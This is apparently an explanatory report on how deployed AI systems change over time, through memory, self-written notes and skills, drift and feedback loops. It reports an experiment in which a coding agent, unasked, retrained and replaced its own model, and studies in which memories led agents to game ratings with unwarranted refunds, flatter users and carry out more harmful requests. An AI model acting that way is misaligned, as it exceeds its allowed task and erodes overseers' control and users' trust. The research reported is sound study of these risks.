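Some researchers expected more progress by now. Transformer quotes Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicting that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Whether that has happened depends partly on the definition of continual learning. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts any lasting improvement from use, including stored memories and instructions that an agent revises itself. Many products now improve in some of these ways while their weights stay fixed.

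Developers have a practical reason to keep weights fixed, besides the risks of forgetting and poisoning. Benchmark results, safety reviews and customers' own tests all apply to one particular set of weights, and *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that invalidating this work is a bigger drawback than the computing needed to learn. It proposes a way for a model to update its weights without changing the released file. Google's Titans design instead freezes the main model and lets a small memory module beside it update its own weights in response to surprising input.

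Research on models that change themselves is moving quickly. Downes discusses a paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues in which a model with 27 billion weights identifies which of its own weights to change. When the researchers gave it a damaged version of itself, it repaired the fault. Downes thinks the paper could come to be seen as a turning point. Repairing a planted fault is a narrower task than learning from months of conversations with strangers, where nobody has marked which lessons are worth keeping.

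An agent with the right tools can also change a model's weights through ordinary retraining. In September 2026, Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reported experiments in which a coding agent received a routine software-maintenance task. Although nobody had told it to train anything, the agent retrained and replaced the model that ran both the application and future copies of the agent. It could do this only because it had access to the weights, training tools and a way to deploy the new model.

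## Changes in behaviour while the weights stay fixed

Few agents can access their own model's weights, but many can write to files that the model will read later. An agent can therefore behave differently from one week to the next without any change to its weights. In the formula y = f(x; w, c), the change is in c, the context.

Each time a language model replies, the software around it combines the instructions, the conversation so far and any notes or documents into one text. The model computes its reply from that text and retains nothing afterwards. Information carries over to later replies only if the software stores it and includes it in the text again.

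### Five ways the context changes

In-context learning is the most short-lived change. Suppose a user pastes in five customer complaints, each marked "urgent" or "can wait", and a sixth with no mark. The model will usually mark the sixth by following the pattern of the other five, even if that pattern is peculiar to the company, such as treating every complaint about a birthday order as urgent. In a new conversation without the examples, the model would fall back on a general idea of urgency.

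Other changes last longer because the text that causes them is stored outside the conversation. An operator may rewrite the system's standing instructions. A company may replace the returns policy that its chatbot searches, so that the chatbot's answers change on the day the policy does. A chatbot may save a note about its user, and an agent may save its own procedure for a job or a small program that does the job.

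| What changes | How long it lasts | Who can see it | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples and messages in a conversation | Until the conversation ends or the older text drops out | The user and the provider | Start a new conversation |
| System instructions | Until someone edits them again | The operator, and users if the operator publishes them | Restore the earlier text |
| Retrieved documents | Until someone changes or removes them | Whoever manages the collection, and users if the system cites its sources | Correct or remove the document |
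| Persistent memory | Until someone deletes it or the system overwrites it | The provider, and users as far as the product displays it | Edit or delete the entry |
| An agent's own notes, tools and procedures | As long as the files exist | Anyone with access to the agent's files | Delete the files or restore older copies |

Users often don't know what a system has stored about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT's memory, found that ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without a detected command from the user. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found a similar share, 95.36% of 7,051 memory updates. The first audit detected commands by searching for explicit wording, so it would have missed a user who mentioned something hoping ChatGPT would remember it.

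A product's list of saved memories may also be incomplete. For *FORGETMENOT* (2026), researchers deleted the chat history of two commercial agents, left the memory on and asked questions about the user. Both agents had stored personal attributes that were missing from the memory they displayed. A user who deletes every entry on the list can't be sure that the system has returned to its earlier behaviour.

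Memory is much easier to inspect in OpenClaw, software that runs an agent on the user's own computer. *Agents of Chaos* describes its memory as plain text files, with a log for each day and a separate file for long-term facts and preferences. The user can open and correct these files. Before the software compresses a conversation that has grown too long, it silently prompts the agent to write down anything worth keeping.

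An OpenClaw agent's instructions are text files too, including one that describes its personality. If the agent can edit that file, its instructions become another form of memory. In the experiments for *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), the researchers didn't let any agent edit this file, to keep the agents' personalities from drifting.

### Grok's instructions in July 2025

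In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI blamed the software around the model. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July restored outdated instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours.

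The news agency JNS reports that xAI blamed the update, not the underlying model, for leading Grok to mirror and amplify extremist posts instead of filtering them out. If so, the messages resulted from two parts of the context: users' posts, which supplied the extremist content, and the old instructions, which changed what Grok did with it. xAI removed the code and promised to publish Grok's new instructions.

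This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". To separate the effects of the two changes, someone would have to run the same model with each set of instructions on the same posts.

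A change in the instructions also does not rule out a problem in the weights, since the output depends on both. Another model given the same outdated instructions might have posted nothing offensive. Czopek thinks Grok's training probably played a role.

People wrote the instructions and released the code, so the incident isn't an example of adaptiveness. It does show how much a deployed system's behaviour can change in a day while its weights stay fixed.

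### One memory from event to action

A system with persistent memory can change its own context, and mistakes can enter at several points in the process. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office assistant that handles staff email.

The assistant first processes two authorised emails, both correct. One tells employee A that their severance payment will be £15,000, and the other tells employee B that theirs will be £25,000. The memory software then summarises them as "Severance payments of £15K-£25K for European staff" and stores the summary. This introduces the first mistake, because the summary turns two individual payments into a general rule for European staff.

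Later, employee C asks what severance to expect. The software finds the summary in its memory and adds it to the context. The assistant replies, "You will receive £20,000." It has made a second mistake by turning a range into a promise of the midpoint. The company has authorised neither the rule nor the promise.

The search worked as intended, and the model's reply was a fairly natural reading of the note. The note did not show that it came from two individual cases. If a manager corrects the reply to C but leaves the note in place, employee D may get the same answer. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "silently authoritative" for memory like this, which a system later treats as legitimate knowledge whatever its origin.

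Mistakes can also occur after the summary is written. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe an assistant in a medical practice that retrieves one diabetic patient's records while answering another and copies details into the reply. The stored records are accurate, but the search retrieved them for the wrong patient. In another case, an email thread includes a corrected ZIP code, but the assistant uses the old one from memory.

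### Agents that learn from their own work

Some agents store lessons from past tasks to do better on later ones. Researchers often call them self-evolving agents, even if the model's weights never change. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such agents also become less safe.

Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of ordinary software problems and summarise the strategies that had helped. They then asked it to write harmful programs, with and without those summaries in its context. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the summaries and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. This rise is smaller than the fall in refusals because many of the agent's attempts failed.

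Another experiment followed a simulated customer service agent for 100 rounds, with ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then suddenly got much worse. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it. After that it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. A single event was enough because the agent could retrieve the memory of it in every later conversation.

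Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models hand-written histories in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. In one, reassurance and deep breathing had pleased earlier patients, and the model gave the same advice to a patient who had been shot. Across 40 such cases, the models gave unsafe responses 71.8% of the time on average, compared with zero without memory. Telling the models to treat memories only as references lowered the rate to 51.4%. Because the researchers wrote the histories to be misleading, these results don't measure how often agents acquire such memories.

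These results don't show whether the content of the memories caused the damage, since any long addition to the context might weaken the effect of a model's safety training. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that had gathered experience only from harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household. The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks, with up to three relevant memories per task. As a control, they replaced the memories with extra system instructions of the same length.

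| Share of harmful web tasks carried out | Before learning | With memories | With extra text of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The control shows that length was not the main cause. Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to the content of notes from successful tasks, which describe how to get things done and almost never when to stop. For example, a note on how to light a stove is harmless in ordinary use but could help the agent if someone asks it to start a fire. The agent carried out more harmful tasks when it retrieved more of these notes.

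Zhao and colleagues then let some agents store memories of refusing harmful tasks. These memories largely prevented the decline in safety, but the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks because they refused too often. *SafeEvolve* (2026) takes a related approach, deliberately accumulating experience about safety and using it to revise both the agent's surrounding software and its model.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues measured how risk changes as an agent's memory grows. They ran an office assistant through streams of up to about 4,000 routine messages and saved a copy of its memory every 200 messages. They then tested the assistant with each copy on the same 40 messages, without letting it save anything new. They counted a failure only if the assistant answered the same message safely with no memory. This design rules out harder messages as the cause of any rise in failures.

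Failures became more common as memory grew for most of the eight types of memory that Al-Tawaha and colleagues tried. Types that searched the whole history for related content failed on roughly 30% to 50% of the test messages from the simulated offices. The failure rate of a type that kept only recent messages stayed flat, often at 10% to 20%. The researchers chose test messages that had already caused trouble in a pilot, so these rates are far above what ordinary users would see. With randomly chosen messages, failures also became more common as memory grew, but at lower rates.

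Keeping only recent messages in memory seems safer, but the assistant then loses what customers wrote months earlier. A possible alternative is to check the retrieved notes before the model answers. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that caught at least 97% of upcoming failures in the two simulated offices. Its other scores imply that about half or more of its warnings were false alarms, which would be tolerable if a warning only made the assistant answer without its memory.

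### Memory and flattery

Memory can also make a chatbot agree too readily with its user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

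Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversations, and with a short memory profile distilled from them.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with full conversations (percentage points) | Change with a memory profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
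| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the student. Context with no information about the user can also have an effect. Filling the context with unrelated machine-written conversations raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

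Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, looked for the step at which memory causes the problem. They generated conversations in which a user holds a mistaken belief about science, medicine or a moral question. They then asked the model about the same subject, giving it either the full conversation or snippets that a commercial memory system had extracted from it. They counted how often a model that answered correctly without any context switched to the user's wrong answer.

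GPT-5.2 switched on 5.7% of the moral questions when given the full conversation, and on 41.2% when given snippets from the memory system Mem0. The snippets averaged 47 tokens, about a sentence or two, and tended to record what the user believed but leave out the assistant's objections. With Mem0, the rate was nearly the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% when the user had admitted the mistake.

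The effect was much smaller on science and medicine, where GPT-5.2 switched its answer on 1.1% of questions with the full conversation and at most 3.7% with any of the three memory systems. Memory also helped when the user was right, as models that had first answered a moral question wrongly switched to the correct answer in 72% to 87% of cases. Models seem to defer to stored notes in general, so whether memory helps depends on whether the notes are accurate.

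Bensal and colleagues removed much of the harm by replacing Mem0's snippets with summaries of similar length that covered both sides of the conversation. The rate on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and accuracy on a separate recall test rose slightly, from 73.6% to 75.7%. The summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old, so they would probably get worse over months of use.

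In those experiments the software extracted memories from every conversation. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, instead studied agents that choose what to write down. In each of their 1,600 tasks, the user made a dubious claim in one chat, then asked three neutral questions in a new session. Only the agent's notes carried over. In one task, a user insisted that throwing things away is never right and asked for a method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent saved this as a preference. When the user later asked for a decluttering guide for a client, the agent told the client to catalogue every item under that method.

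Across sixteen models and two agent programs, the agent's answers in the second chat relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where it had saved the claim and 35.6% of runs where it had not. In 38.8% of runs, the saved note presented the claim as more authoritative than the user had. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of saving, because an agent that finds a claim convincing is more likely both to save it and to repeat it later.

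Mao and colleagues also tried to repair the damage in one model, MiniMax-M3. Editing the note worked better than correcting the agent in conversation. It lowered the failure rate from 36.3% to 30.3% in one agent program and from 37.9% to 31.6% in the other. The drop is modest partly because this model had saved the claim in only about 23% of its runs, so most runs had no note to edit.

Newer models failed much less often. GPT-5.5 failed in 71% of runs in one agent program and 53% in the other, while GPT-6 Sol failed in 15% and 13%. GPT-6 Sol also saved the claims less often. The surrounding software also affected the failure rate. With the same weights, GLM-5.1 failed in 70% of runs in one program and 21% in the other.

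### Tools and procedures that agents write

An agent can also save a program it wrote for one task and reuse it in another. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks to see whether security flaws carry over. In one pair, the agent first wrote a tool to unpack an archive into a folder. In the second task, the archive might contain a file path designed to overwrite part of the system. Across all pairs and averaged over eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time. In 34.5% of cases the saved tool was flawed, and in another 31% the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks. An agent that wrote fresh code each time might make similar mistakes, but a flaw in a saved tool stays there until somebody fixes it.

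The order of an agent's steps can change too. Shao and colleagues used a program that automatically rearranged a coding agent's procedure to raise its test scores. The resulting procedure was seemingly harmless: generate three solutions and choose the best. With it, the agent's refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the selection step favoured more detailed solutions, which were often more harmful. In the formula, this is a change in f, the software around the model.

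Whether self-written procedures improve an agent's work depends on how it produces them. Many current agents can load "skills", which are folders of written instructions for one type of task, sometimes with scripts and templates. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks in areas such as finance, science and office work. For three leading agents, skills prepared by human experts raised the success rate by 18 to 25 percentage points. When the same agents wrote their own skills first, their success rate was 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills. Some never opened the skills they had written, some had spent too much effort writing them, and some followed instructions that were wrong but confidently worded.

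That experiment gave the agents no chance to learn from using their skills. *FinSkillBench* (2026) also found that self-written skills seldom helped at the first attempt, but suggests that they might help if agents kept, tested and corrected them over time. Two other studies support this. In *Skill∞* (2026), an agent built on GPT-6 Luna succeeded on 45.5% of tasks without skills and 42.9% with skills it had written in one go. It succeeded on 60.7% with skills that a program had improved and 56.4% with skills written by human experts.

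*MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports a rise from 74.9% to 85.2%, which is also higher than the result for human-written skills. Both figures cover only the 47 tasks for which the agent had produced a skill, so the gain across all tasks could be smaller. Neither result shows whether the improved skills made the agents more willing to carry out harmful requests, as the notes did in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

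### Whether stored memory makes a system adaptive

Under the European Commission's same-input test, whether a system with stored notes has adapted depends on whether the notes are part of the system or part of its input. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran nearly the same test when they gave an assistant the same 40 messages with successive copies of its memory. The results changed, so the assistant was adaptive if its memory is part of the system.

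Researchers treat memory both as part of the agent and as part of the model's input. Shao and colleagues define an agent as a model, a memory, a set of tools and a workflow. Zhao and colleagues write the output as π([x; M(x)]), where π is the model, x the task and M(x) the memories retrieved for it, but they still call the whole arrangement a self-evolving agent. Both accounts are correct, because Shao's definition describes the agent and Zhao's notation describes the model within it.

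Ordinary databases provide a good argument for treating memory as input. A bank's website shows a different balance after every payment, but nobody would call it self-learning. If storing any record counted as adaptation, almost every program that saves data would be adaptive, and the term would be of little use to an assessor.

However, users send only a message, and the product adds notes that it selected and stored itself, often without their knowledge, so users don't supply the notes in the ordinary sense. The Commission's guidelines list memory, storage devices and instructions among the components of a machine-based system. This places stored data inside the system, but the support is weak because "memory" there refers to hardware.

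Treating memory as input would also allow weights to be treated as input, since they are stored numbers that a program loads before it computes anything. A system that retrained itself every night would then never adapt, because only its inputs would count as having changed. Any workable reading has to count some stored data as part of the system, and data that the system wrote and will use again are a natural candidate.

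The bank example still shows that not every stored record should count. It helps to ask whether the stored information changes how the system responds to things the information isn't about. A saved postcode changes only the answers to questions about the postcode. But some agents have learned something in the ordinary sense of the word. One rewarded refund changed how Shao and colleagues' agent treated other customers, and notes about harmless chores changed how Zhao and colleagues' agents responded to harmful requests.

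An assessor can't always tell the two apart by reading the notes. In Mao and colleagues' tests, a saved opinion on one subject raised the failure rate on a different subject by about 20 points, although many of the notes would have looked like simple preference records. The assessor would have to run the same questions with and without the stored notes.

On this reading, persistent memory and self-written procedures can make a system adaptive, as can in-context learning if the system saves what it learned.

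## Changes in the world around a deployed system

A system can get worse without changing, as a spam filter does when spammers change their wording. The European Commission's same-input test would detect no adaptation here, because the filter still gives every old message the same score.

Developers fit a system's weights to data from a particular period, and the weights continue to reflect that period. The OECD's 2022 framework therefore distinguishes the data used to train a system "in the lab" from the data it receives "in the field". Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in which outputs are correct, that alters its performance.

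### Two kinds of drift

Let x be an input, such as a loan application. Let y now be the right answer, such as whether the borrower repays, and not the system's output as before. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, split the probability of meeting a particular x and y together into two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x)

P(x) is how often each kind of input occurs. P(y|x) is how likely each answer is to be right for a given input. Either can change while the other stays the same.

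Researchers call a change in P(x), the distribution of a model's inputs, covariate drift or virtual drift. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of a business whose customer base changes after it starts making predictions from customers' social and economic circumstances. Suppose a lender's model is wrong about 5% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones. If the self-employed go from 10% of applicants to 50%, the overall error rate rises from 6.5% to 12.5%, even though people in each group repay as they did before.

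A change in P(y|x) is usually called concept drift or real drift. During a recession, loan applicants with the same income, job and debts as last year's may default more often. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* gives the example of a new operating procedure in a hospital, which can change outcomes for patients who arrive in much the same condition as earlier ones.

The lender can detect a change in P(x) without knowing who repaid, by comparing recent applications with the training data. A common measure is the population stability index:

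PSI = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / bᵢ)

Here bᵢ is the share of the training data in category i, and aᵢ is the share of recent data in that category. Identical shares give zero, and analysts usually treat anything above 0.25 as a large change. The lender's shift towards the self-employed gives 0.88.

No such check works when only P(y|x) changes. The applications look the same and the model gives them the same scores, so the lender has to wait for the repayments to detect the change. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) demonstrated this on 1.37 million loans from the American company Lending Club. When Solozobov altered only the outcomes, four monitors that tracked the inputs and the model's scores did not change at all in any period. This was inevitable because none of them used outcomes, but it shows that stable readings from such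 monitors do not prove that a model still works.

A model's own uncertainty estimates don't help detect a change in P(y|x), the relationship between inputs and outcomes, when the distribution of inputs stays the same. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves that no way of combining a fixed set of error estimates detects such a change better than chance. In practice, the inputs often change too, and that change can serve as a warning.

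It can take a long time to find out whether a system's answers were right. Solozobov puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for payment fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. Meanwhile, alarms based on changes in the inputs may be false, because with enough data even a trivial difference is statistically significant. He cites a study of supply-chain models in which every statistical test found a significant change, but none of the changes mattered in practice.

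### How quickly models decay

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured the decline in model performance over time across four industries. Their 32 datasets covered the weather in Basel, patient delays at four clinics, flight delays at 15 US airports and the prices of 11 stocks. They trained four standard types of model on a year of data and tested them on later data, using thousands of random combinations of training date and model age. Performance got worse in 91% of the 128 pairings of model and dataset.

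That figure counts how many pairings got worse, not how badly, and *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that it doesn't estimate the proportion of medical AI tools that will degrade. On one dataset, a linear model stayed accurate for years, while a neural network began to fail after one year.

A fixed model's expected error can change only if P(x, y) changes, so this ageing must involve some drift. Vela and colleagues describe it as a separate phenomenon that drift can trigger but doesn't entirely explain. Their results better support the narrower conclusion that the amount of drift visible in the data is a poor predictor of how much a particular model's performance will decline.

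In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which their models and alert thresholds stayed the same. His measures included AUROC and the calibration slope. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't (0.5 is chance). The calibration slope is 1 when predicted risks are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme.

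| System | AUROC before release, in months 0–5, and later | Calibration slope before release, in months 0–5, and later |
|---|---|---|
| Patient deterioration | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis from laboratory data | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| 30-day outcome from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In the first two systems, calibration had clearly worsened within six months, while the ranking of patients had barely changed. A hospital that monitored only the ranking would have noticed the problem late. If staff respond whenever the predicted risk passes 10%, poor calibration leads them to respond to too many or too few patients, even if the ranking is right.

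The decline was more closely associated with missing and late data than with changes in the patients' demographics. For the first two systems, the gaps were largest in recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished staff notes. A hospital can count missing inputs as soon as the system makes a prediction, whereas confirmed diagnoses for the third system took two to eight weeks. These associations come from one organisation and don't prove that the gaps caused the decline. Some of the apparent decline could also have occurred because staff acted on warnings and prevented the predicted outcomes.

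Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) avoided that last problem in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, since nobody acted on their predictions. They trained a model on 133,814 emergency visits to a hospital in Western Australia in 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients would be admitted, then tested it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. Adding up the admission probabilities for one day's patients gives a forecast of the beds needed that day.

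The frozen model's bed forecast was wrong by an average of 7.42 beds a day. Retraining every six months reduced the error to 4.02 beds, and retraining every three months reduced it to 4.48, but the difference between the two schedules was too small to distinguish from chance. The frozen model still ranked patients by risk slightly better than in its training period, with an average AUROC of 0.875. A model can rank patients well and still forecast beds badly. For example, adding five percentage points to every patient's predicted risk would leave their order unchanged but add five beds to the forecast for every hundred patients.

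Even with retraining, the bed forecasts got worse over the six years. Williams and colleagues retrained on all previous data each time, so years of older visits may have outweighed a recent shift. The worst quarter was early 2022, during Western Australia's first major wave of COVID-19.

*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* reports a similar benefit from retraining. The average gap between predicted and actual admission rates was 0.031 with weekly retraining and 0.052 with none. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes how declining performance would affect patients, using a sepsis model trained on intensive care data from 2008 to 2010. Among 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, of whom 11 had sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms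 than it would have in 2008 to 2010.

A model's performance can also decay slowly. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a study of Hong Kong's public hospitals, a model trained on 2008 data still had an AUROC of 0.85 on patients from 2018, compared with 0.88 for a model trained on 2017 data. However, these figures measure only how well the models ranked patients. Ranking also held up in Western Australia, even though the bed forecasts failed.

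A model's score can fall even if the model hasn't decayed. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* reports that PR-AUC, a common score, was 0.881 over the first month of testing and 0.777 over the full year. But insurers also denied a smaller share of claims over the full year (33.0%) than in the first month (44.8%), and PR-AUC tends to fall when the event a model predicts becomes rarer. AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common denials are, fell by only 0.035.

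### Predictions that change the outcome

Some drift comes from feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence the data it later receives or learns from. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative because they affect the outcome they predict.

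Suppose the bank retrains its model regularly. It collects data while the current model is in use, finds the model that would have done best on those data, puts that model into use and starts again. In symbols:

θₜ₊₁ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

θ stands for the model's parameters, and θₜ for their values after t rounds. D(θₜ) is the distribution of data that arises while that model is in use, Z is one example from it, and ℓ is the loss, a measure of error. "Argmin" means the θ that makes the expected loss E smallest.

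Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

A change of one unit in θ moves the distribution of data by at most ε, so a small ε means that the data respond only weakly to the model. The loss must curve upwards everywhere by at least γ, so that the best model is clearly better than its neighbours. The slope of the loss must change by at most β per unit of change in the data or the parameters. Retraining converges to a stable model if ε is small enough, and each round then shrinks the distance to that model to at most εβ/γ of what it was.

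If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, emphasises that the guarantee needs all of them. A neural network's loss generally lacks the required curvature, so the theorem does not cover most current AI models, although retraining them may still converge.

A small example shows both possibilities. Suppose the bank predicts that θ% of a group of borrowers will default. If it predicted zero, it would charge its lowest interest rate and 10% would default. Each percentage point of predicted default raises the interest rate and adds k points to actual defaults, so the average outcome is 10 + kθ. Each retraining sets the prediction to the average just observed:

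θₜ₊₁ = 10 + kθₜ

| Prediction | k = 0.5 | k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 |
| After one retraining | 10 | 10 |
| After two | 15 | 22 |
| After three | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| In the long run | Settles at 20 | Grows without limit |

If the loss is the squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is the size of k, so the condition is that k lies between −1 and 1. The prediction then settles at 10 / (1 − k). With k = 1.2 each increase in the prediction causes a larger increase in defaults, and the predictions run away. (A real default rate can't exceed 100%, so the growth would stop there or when the bank stopped lending.)

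A negative k describes self-defeating predictions. If a traffic app forecasts a jam, drivers avoid the road and the jam may not happen. With k = −1, the predictions would alternate between 0 and 10 forever.

Convergence doesn't guarantee a good result for the bank or its borrowers. With k = 0.5, the bank ends up predicting that 20% will default, and 20% do, so its model looks perfectly calibrated. But half of those defaults happen only because of the interest rates the bank set using its predictions. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model from an optimal one, which has the lowest error once its own effect on the data is counted. Under certain conditions, the two are close together when predictions affect the data only weakly, but neither standard includes the borrowers' interests.

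*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that feedback loops are weaker when only some of the data respond to the model. Suppose k is 1.2 but the prediction affects interest rates for only half the borrowers. The average outcome becomes 10 + 0.6θ, and retraining settles at 25.

The bank would not normally know k, but it could estimate k by offering lower rates to randomly chosen borrowers and comparing their defaults with everyone else's. Perdomo and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, so it does not cover changes with outside causes, such as a recession.

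### Records that reflect the system's own decisions

In the bank's case, predictions change how people behave. Even when behaviour stays the same, a system's data can become misleading if its decisions determine what gets recorded. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses software that uses crime records to decide where to send police.

One model of predictive policing has one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn contains red balls for A and black balls for B, in proportion to the crimes recorded in each. Every day the software draws a ball, sends the officer to that district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the software adds another ball of the same colour. The officer can't discover crimes in the other district that day.

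Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of discovering a crime on a visit to district A and an 11% chance in district B. In the long run, the software sends the officer to B practically every day, although patrols in proportion to crime would go there only about 52% of the time. B's slightly higher rate adds crime records a little faster, the extra records bring more visits, and those visits produce more records. If the two rates are equal, the long-run split depends on the starting records and on chance, so the software's patrol allocation still doesn't reflect that the districts are alike.

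The software treats the number of recorded crimes as a measure of crime, but that number depends on the crime rate multiplied by the number of patrols. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding records in proportion to how often the police visit. Suppose the officer has a 10% chance of discovering a crime on each day in either district, and over 100 days spends 90 in A and 10 in B. The officer will record about nine crimes in A and one in B. Dropping 90% of A's records and 10% of B's leaves an average of 0.9 in each, which correctly shows equal rates.

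They tested the correction in simulations based on estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California. In one comparison of two areas, the right share of patrols for the first was 56.7%. The uncorrected urn eventually sent every patrol there, while the corrected one settled close to the right share. The correction also worked on PredPol, a commercial program, without changes to its internal workings, although PredPol's predictions remained noisy. Crimes reported by residents weakened the loop but did not remove it.

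The correction discards most of the data (about eight records out of ten in the example above) and requires at least some visits to both districts. It also assumes that police discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real crime reporting is uneven across areas and types of crime, and that their solution might fail as a result.

### Freezing or adapting

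A deployed system is exposed to drift if it is frozen, and to feedback loops and bad data if it keeps learning. Vela and colleagues call this a choice between "two evils" and report that healthcare and other high-risk industries have preferred to avoid automatic retraining.

A frozen system still affects the world, but the effect doesn't compound. If the bank with k = 1.2 froze its prediction at 10%, defaults would rise to 22% and stay there. The prediction would be 12 percentage points too low, but this error would be constant, so the bank could measure and correct it.

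| | Favours freezing | Favours updating |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of drift | Performance stays adequate for years | Performance falls within months |
| Right answers | They arrive late or are unreliable | They arrive quickly and are reliable |
| Effect of the system on its data | Its decisions change the outcomes or what gets recorded | The same outcomes occur and get recorded whatever it does |
| Source of the data | Strangers who might gain by corrupting them | Trusted staff or instruments |
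| Control over updates | Nobody can test or reverse them | Staff test each version and can restore the last one |

The emergency department model in Western Australia is well suited to updating because staff soon know whether each patient was admitted, and they record it whatever the model predicted. Retraining twice a year was enough to get the benefit, so continuous learning was unnecessary. Predictive policing is a poor candidate for updating unless the records are corrected first, because each update uses data that the previous version helped to create.

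*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends retraining a system only after investigating why its performance fell. If laboratory results are arriving late, as in some of Kopanitsa's systems, the hospital may do better to repair the data feed than to train a model to work without them. If the model's ranking is still good but its probabilities are wrong, staff can often adjust its scores with a simple formula fitted to recent outcomes, without changing the model.

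Some drift is temporary. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that predicts missed appointments at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. During severe weather, missed appointments rose by about 5.5 percentage points and the model's AUROC, normally 0.646, fell by up to 0.084. Retraining on a week of storms would make little sense, because the old patterns would return when the weather improved. Pausing the system may be better. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, early in the pandemic, after nurses reported too many alerts.

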